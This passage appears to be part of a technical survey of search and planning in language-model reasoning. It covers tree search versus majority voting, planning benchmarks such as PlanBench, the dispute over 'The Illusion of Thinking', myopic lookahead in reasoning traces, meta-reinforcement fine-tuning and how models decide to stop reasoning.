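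Later work has put tree search back into training. *DeepSearch* (2025) makes every node 256 tokens long, so it doesn't have to define a reasoning step. This allows about 64 nodes in a 16,384-token solution. With longer nodes, the tree had fewer branches and the search was less likely to find a correct solution.

### Trees and chains at equal cost

The usual alternatives to one long chain are simpler than AlphaZero's search. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) defines two of them. Best-of-N writes N complete chains and keeps the highest-scoring one. Beam search scores partial chains after every step and continues only the best few. Majority voting picks the most common final answer, so it needs no scorer.

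Long chains of thought do best when each step depends on the last. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model had to carry out a long series of simple steps. Majority voting over answers given without written reasoning, using as many tokens as a chain of thought, did only slightly better than a single direct answer and much worse than the chain. Voting can't add sequential steps that none of the samples had, though it can correct occasional errors.

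Separate attempts become more useful once a model can already write long chains. R1's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 79.8% with one chain to 86.7% with majority voting. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that independent solutions also beat solutions written one after another, with the model seeing its earlier ones each time. It considers three possible reasons: combining answers helps, long contexts hurt, or seeing an old answer discourages exploration.

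The results of tree search depend heavily on the scorer. In 2024 Charlie Snell and co-workers compared beam search with best-of-N on mathematics problems, using the same number of generated solutions for each. Beam search did better when that number was small but often worse when it was large. On easy problems, more search could lower accuracy because it found steps that the scorer overrated. A version that looked further ahead before scoring generally did worst for the amount of computation it used.

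Also in 2024, Ziru Chen and co-workers found that a scorer needed to be at least 90% accurate before tree search clearly beat ranking complete answers, and the models they tested weren't accurate enough. *Chain-in-Tree* (2025) cites this work for the estimate that tree search is often 10 to 20 times slower than simpler methods. It proposes branching only where the model seems to need it. According to the survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025), Tree of Thoughts sometimes does worse than a single chain of thought or a majority vote.

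Papers measure compute differently, which makes their results hard to compare. One may count tokens and another simulations, and some leave out the compute used by the scorer. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) therefore calls for a standard way of reporting compute. So far, the evidence favours tree search where the values are accurate, as in chess, and gives little reason to expect a large benefit when a model has to score its own unfinished reasoning.

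### From failed benchmarks to competitive planners

Planning benchmarks test whether written reasoning produces valid plans, whatever method the model uses. On *PlanBench* (2022), GPT-4 solved 26 of 600 Blocks World problems when they were renamed with misleading names, and 12 of 600 with random names. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that a model fine-tuned for planning scored 0% on renamed problems and tended to go back to the original Blocks World actions.

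Reasoning models did better. In 2024 Karthik Valmeekam and co-workers reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of a renamed set. These problems were small, with at most five blocks.

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a much harder test, and its results now include a 2026 model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The test has 360 new tasks in eight domains from a planning competition, including Blocks World tasks with up to 477 blocks. The models could write reasoning but couldn't use tools, and a separate program checked every plan. Scorpion Maidu, a conventional search program that won one of the competition's tracks, had 30 minutes per task.

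| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers (collecting samples and images) | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner (collecting tools and tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 |
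| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 |

GPT-5 solved 205 tasks with the original names but only 152 with scrambled names, so familiar words still helped it a lot. Gemini sometimes identified the domain from its structure alone, which could let it use what it remembered about that domain. But it never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner this way, and it solved only seven fewer tasks in those domains when the names were scrambled.

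The claim that language models can't find valid plans is therefore out of date. Kambhampati and colleagues are still right that a language model can't guarantee its plan is valid and needs an outside check. Gemini also used far more computing power than the conventional planner, which ran on a single processor core.

The results by domain suggest that the models often find a general rule and apply it. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do especially well where the actions repeat, as in Childsnack and Spanner. In Blocks World, Gemini often used the table-first rule, which needs almost no search. Sokoban has no such simple rule, and Gemini solved fewer tasks there than the search program. But simple rules also work for the lift in Miconic, and Gemini solved nine fewer tasks there than the search program. The size of the problems probably matters too.

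### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size, even when the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle. The models also wrote less reasoning on puzzles that were too hard for them, although they had not reached their token limit.

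Critics replied that some of the tests were unfair. The Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs needs 32,767 moves, so writing them all out could exceed a model's output limit. In River Crossing, where pairs of people cross in a small boat under certain rules, some larger puzzles had no solution. The Apple researchers agreed that they should consider only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, but pointed out that models failed on these too. They found the same pattern in Checker Jumping, which needs far fewer moves than the Tower of Hanoi.

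*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated two of the tests and partly supported both sides. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs, which needs only 255 moves, so the output limit didn't fully explain their failures. But they solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable versions.

The River Crossing result is less impressive than it sounds because puzzles that large are solvable only if the boat holds at least four people, and a boat that size makes them easy. Two pairs cross together, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. The Tower of Hanoi also has a simple rule for each move. These tests therefore mostly measure whether a model can carry out a long procedure without mistakes, and reveal less about whether it can search.

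### Wide but shallow exploration

Studies suggest that reasoning models often search unsystematically. In 2025 Jiahao Lu and co-workers described them as wanderers that repeat work, make invalid steps and draw conclusions their reasoning doesn't support. Small lapses matter more when a solution takes more steps. If a search misses the right branch one time in ten at each step, it finds a two-step solution 81% of the time but a 20-step solution about 12% of the time.

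*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) tested models on a game in which players discover new elements by combining old ones. R1 did nearly as well as people but worse than o1. It repeated fewer combinations than traditional language models did, but made more failed attempts at new combinations than people or o1 did.

The most detailed evidence comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They had 27 language models play four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board, with pieces allowed on any empty square. For the 14 models whose full reasoning they could read, they had GPT-5 turn each chain of thought into a tree of the moves it mentioned.

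Models that considered more moves tended to win more often. One model, GPT-OSS-120B, also won more when set to reason for longer. The gain seemed to come from considering more first moves, because looking further ahead didn't predict success after controlling for the number of first moves considered. On average, the models' deepest line was 1.8 moves long, counting both sides. Earlier research estimated that human players look four to six moves ahead, but it inferred this from their choices rather than from written reasoning.

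Chen and colleagues then tested whether the deeper parts of a tree affected the move. Suppose a model considers moves X and Y, and a simple formula scores the positions:

| Move | Score straight after the move | Score after the opponent's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | −3 |
| Y | 2 | 1 |

A player who looks only at the position after their own move picks X, while one who takes the reply into account picks Y. A mixture of the two has a weight γ on the later position:

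value = (1 − γ) × score now + γ × score after the reply

In this example, the choice switches to Y when γ is above about 0.43. Chen and colleagues fitted γ to the language models' real choices and found it was close to zero for every model. The short-sighted rule also predicted the models' moves better than the full tree did. Earlier work had found the opposite for human players.

They also edited the reasoning of three models and had them choose again. Deleting the final statement of the decision changed the move in at most 2.1% of turns. Deleting everything else about the chosen move as well changed it in 32% to 60% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences reduced this to between 2.5% and 4.5%, and restoring the deeper analysis too made almost no further difference.

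So the written reasoning affects the answer, but most of the effect seems to come from which moves the model mentions and how it first evaluates them. The editing experiment may understate the value of looking ahead, because a paragraph about a move's immediate consequences could contain a verdict the model reached by working through later moves. Keeping that verdict would make the later moves redundant. The fitted values of γ don't have this problem, but they depend on a simple scoring formula and come from a single game.

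### Learning how to search

Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems resembles meta-learning, with the model's own text serving as its memory. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes improving at run time by learning, which changes the model's state, from improving through extra computation, such as search. Training can connect the two by teaching a model when more computation is worth using.

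Violet Xiang and co-workers made a related argument in 2025 when they proposed "Meta-CoT". A textbook proof leaves out the attempts that led to the solution, so a model trained on such proofs learns to write solutions but not how to find them. Meta-CoT would first train a model on written records of searches, then use reinforcement learning to improve its search procedure. The proposal is mainly a research programme, though Stream of Search supports the first stage and R1 supports the second.

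Models also appear to learn a search procedure more easily from examples than by discovering it themselves. DeepSeek trained two 32-billion-parameter models. The one trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, and the one trained on 800,000 examples produced with R1 scored 72.6%. On the star graph, Xu and colleagues found that models that failed to discover a long backward search could learn it from written examples.

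Yuxiao Qu and co-workers developed the connection to meta-reinforcement learning in 2025. In earlier work, such as Duan and colleagues' experiments, an agent could use its first episodes in a new task to do better in later ones. Qu and co-workers divide a chain of thought into stretches and treat each as an episode. If *pⱼ* is the chance that the model would answer correctly if it had to stop after stretch *j*, then

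progress in stretch *j* = pⱼ − pⱼ₋₁

Their method, meta-reinforcement fine-tuning, adds a bonus for this progress to the usual reward for a correct answer. Two invented runs show why it could help:

| Stretches done | Chance of a correct answer, run 1 | Chance of a correct answer, run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Both runs end with the same chance of success, so a reward for the final answer alone would be the same for both on average. The shortfalls, 1 − *pⱼ*, add up to 1.8 over the three stretches of the first run and 0.5 over those of the second. The progress bonus rewards the stretch that raised the chance of success and gives nothing for the wasted last stretch of the second run.

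This training improved accuracy on mathematics problems two to three times as much as ordinary reinforcement learning did, and the resulting models used tokens about 1.5 times as efficiently. But the models were small, and their accuracy rose by only one or two percentage points on average. Qu and co-workers also found that existing reasoning models often made little progress in the later parts of their reasoning, and that stopping earlier and taking a majority vote among several answers could work better.

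Reasoning training comes closest here to the view of planning as repeating a computation until a loss is low, because the shortfall is a loss that each stretch of reasoning should reduce. But the training program estimates the shortfall by sampling answers and comparing them with the known solution. At run time there is no known solution, so the model has to rely on whatever ability to judge progress it has learned.

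### Checking an answer and deciding when to stop

Some systems make the check explicit. *LogicTrack* (2026) uses formal logic software to score each step of a model's reasoning. The model rewrites any step that scores below 0.8, up to twice at each position. *Thoughts-as-Planning* (Liu, Yu and Wu, 2026) uses a learned scorer instead. It predicts the reward that each of several edits to a chain of thought would lead to, then applies the best one. The reported gains from this purpose-built loop were modest, at 1.7 to 3.6 points on the main benchmarks.

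A reasoning model has no separate scorer unless someone adds one. It checks its work by generating more text with the same network, which works best when the check is mechanical, as with the arithmetic in the game of 24. Kambhampati and colleagues found that GPT-4's self-criticism made its graph colouring worse. Reinforcement learning encourages more careful checking, because finding a mistake can lead to a reward, but models trained this way can still be confidently wrong.

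R1's results on AIME 2024 give a rough idea of how much a perfect judge would improve on majority voting. At least one of 64 attempts was correct for 90.0% of the problems, while majority voting got 86.7%. Since there are only 30 problems, a perfect judge would have got just one more right. It would help more when the correct answer is rare, since a majority vote would then reject it.

The model stops reasoning when it predicts a token that marks the end of its thinking. Training shapes that prediction, and the model doesn't compare an explicit loss with a threshold. R1 used fewer than 100 tokens for questions like 1 + 1, under 7,000 for simple competition problems and more than 18,000 for the hardest. We would expect this pattern if R1 stopped when its answer seemed good enough, or if it had learned how much text usually goes with each kind of problem.

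Other results fit a learned habit better than a planning loop. Some reasoning models write long analyses of trivial sums, and in the Apple experiments they wrote less once a puzzle was too hard for them to solve. A loop that ran until its loss was low would stop early on the sums and continue on the hard puzzles until it ran out of tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro behaved more like such a loop on Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks. It reasoned for much longer when the names were scrambled, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens.
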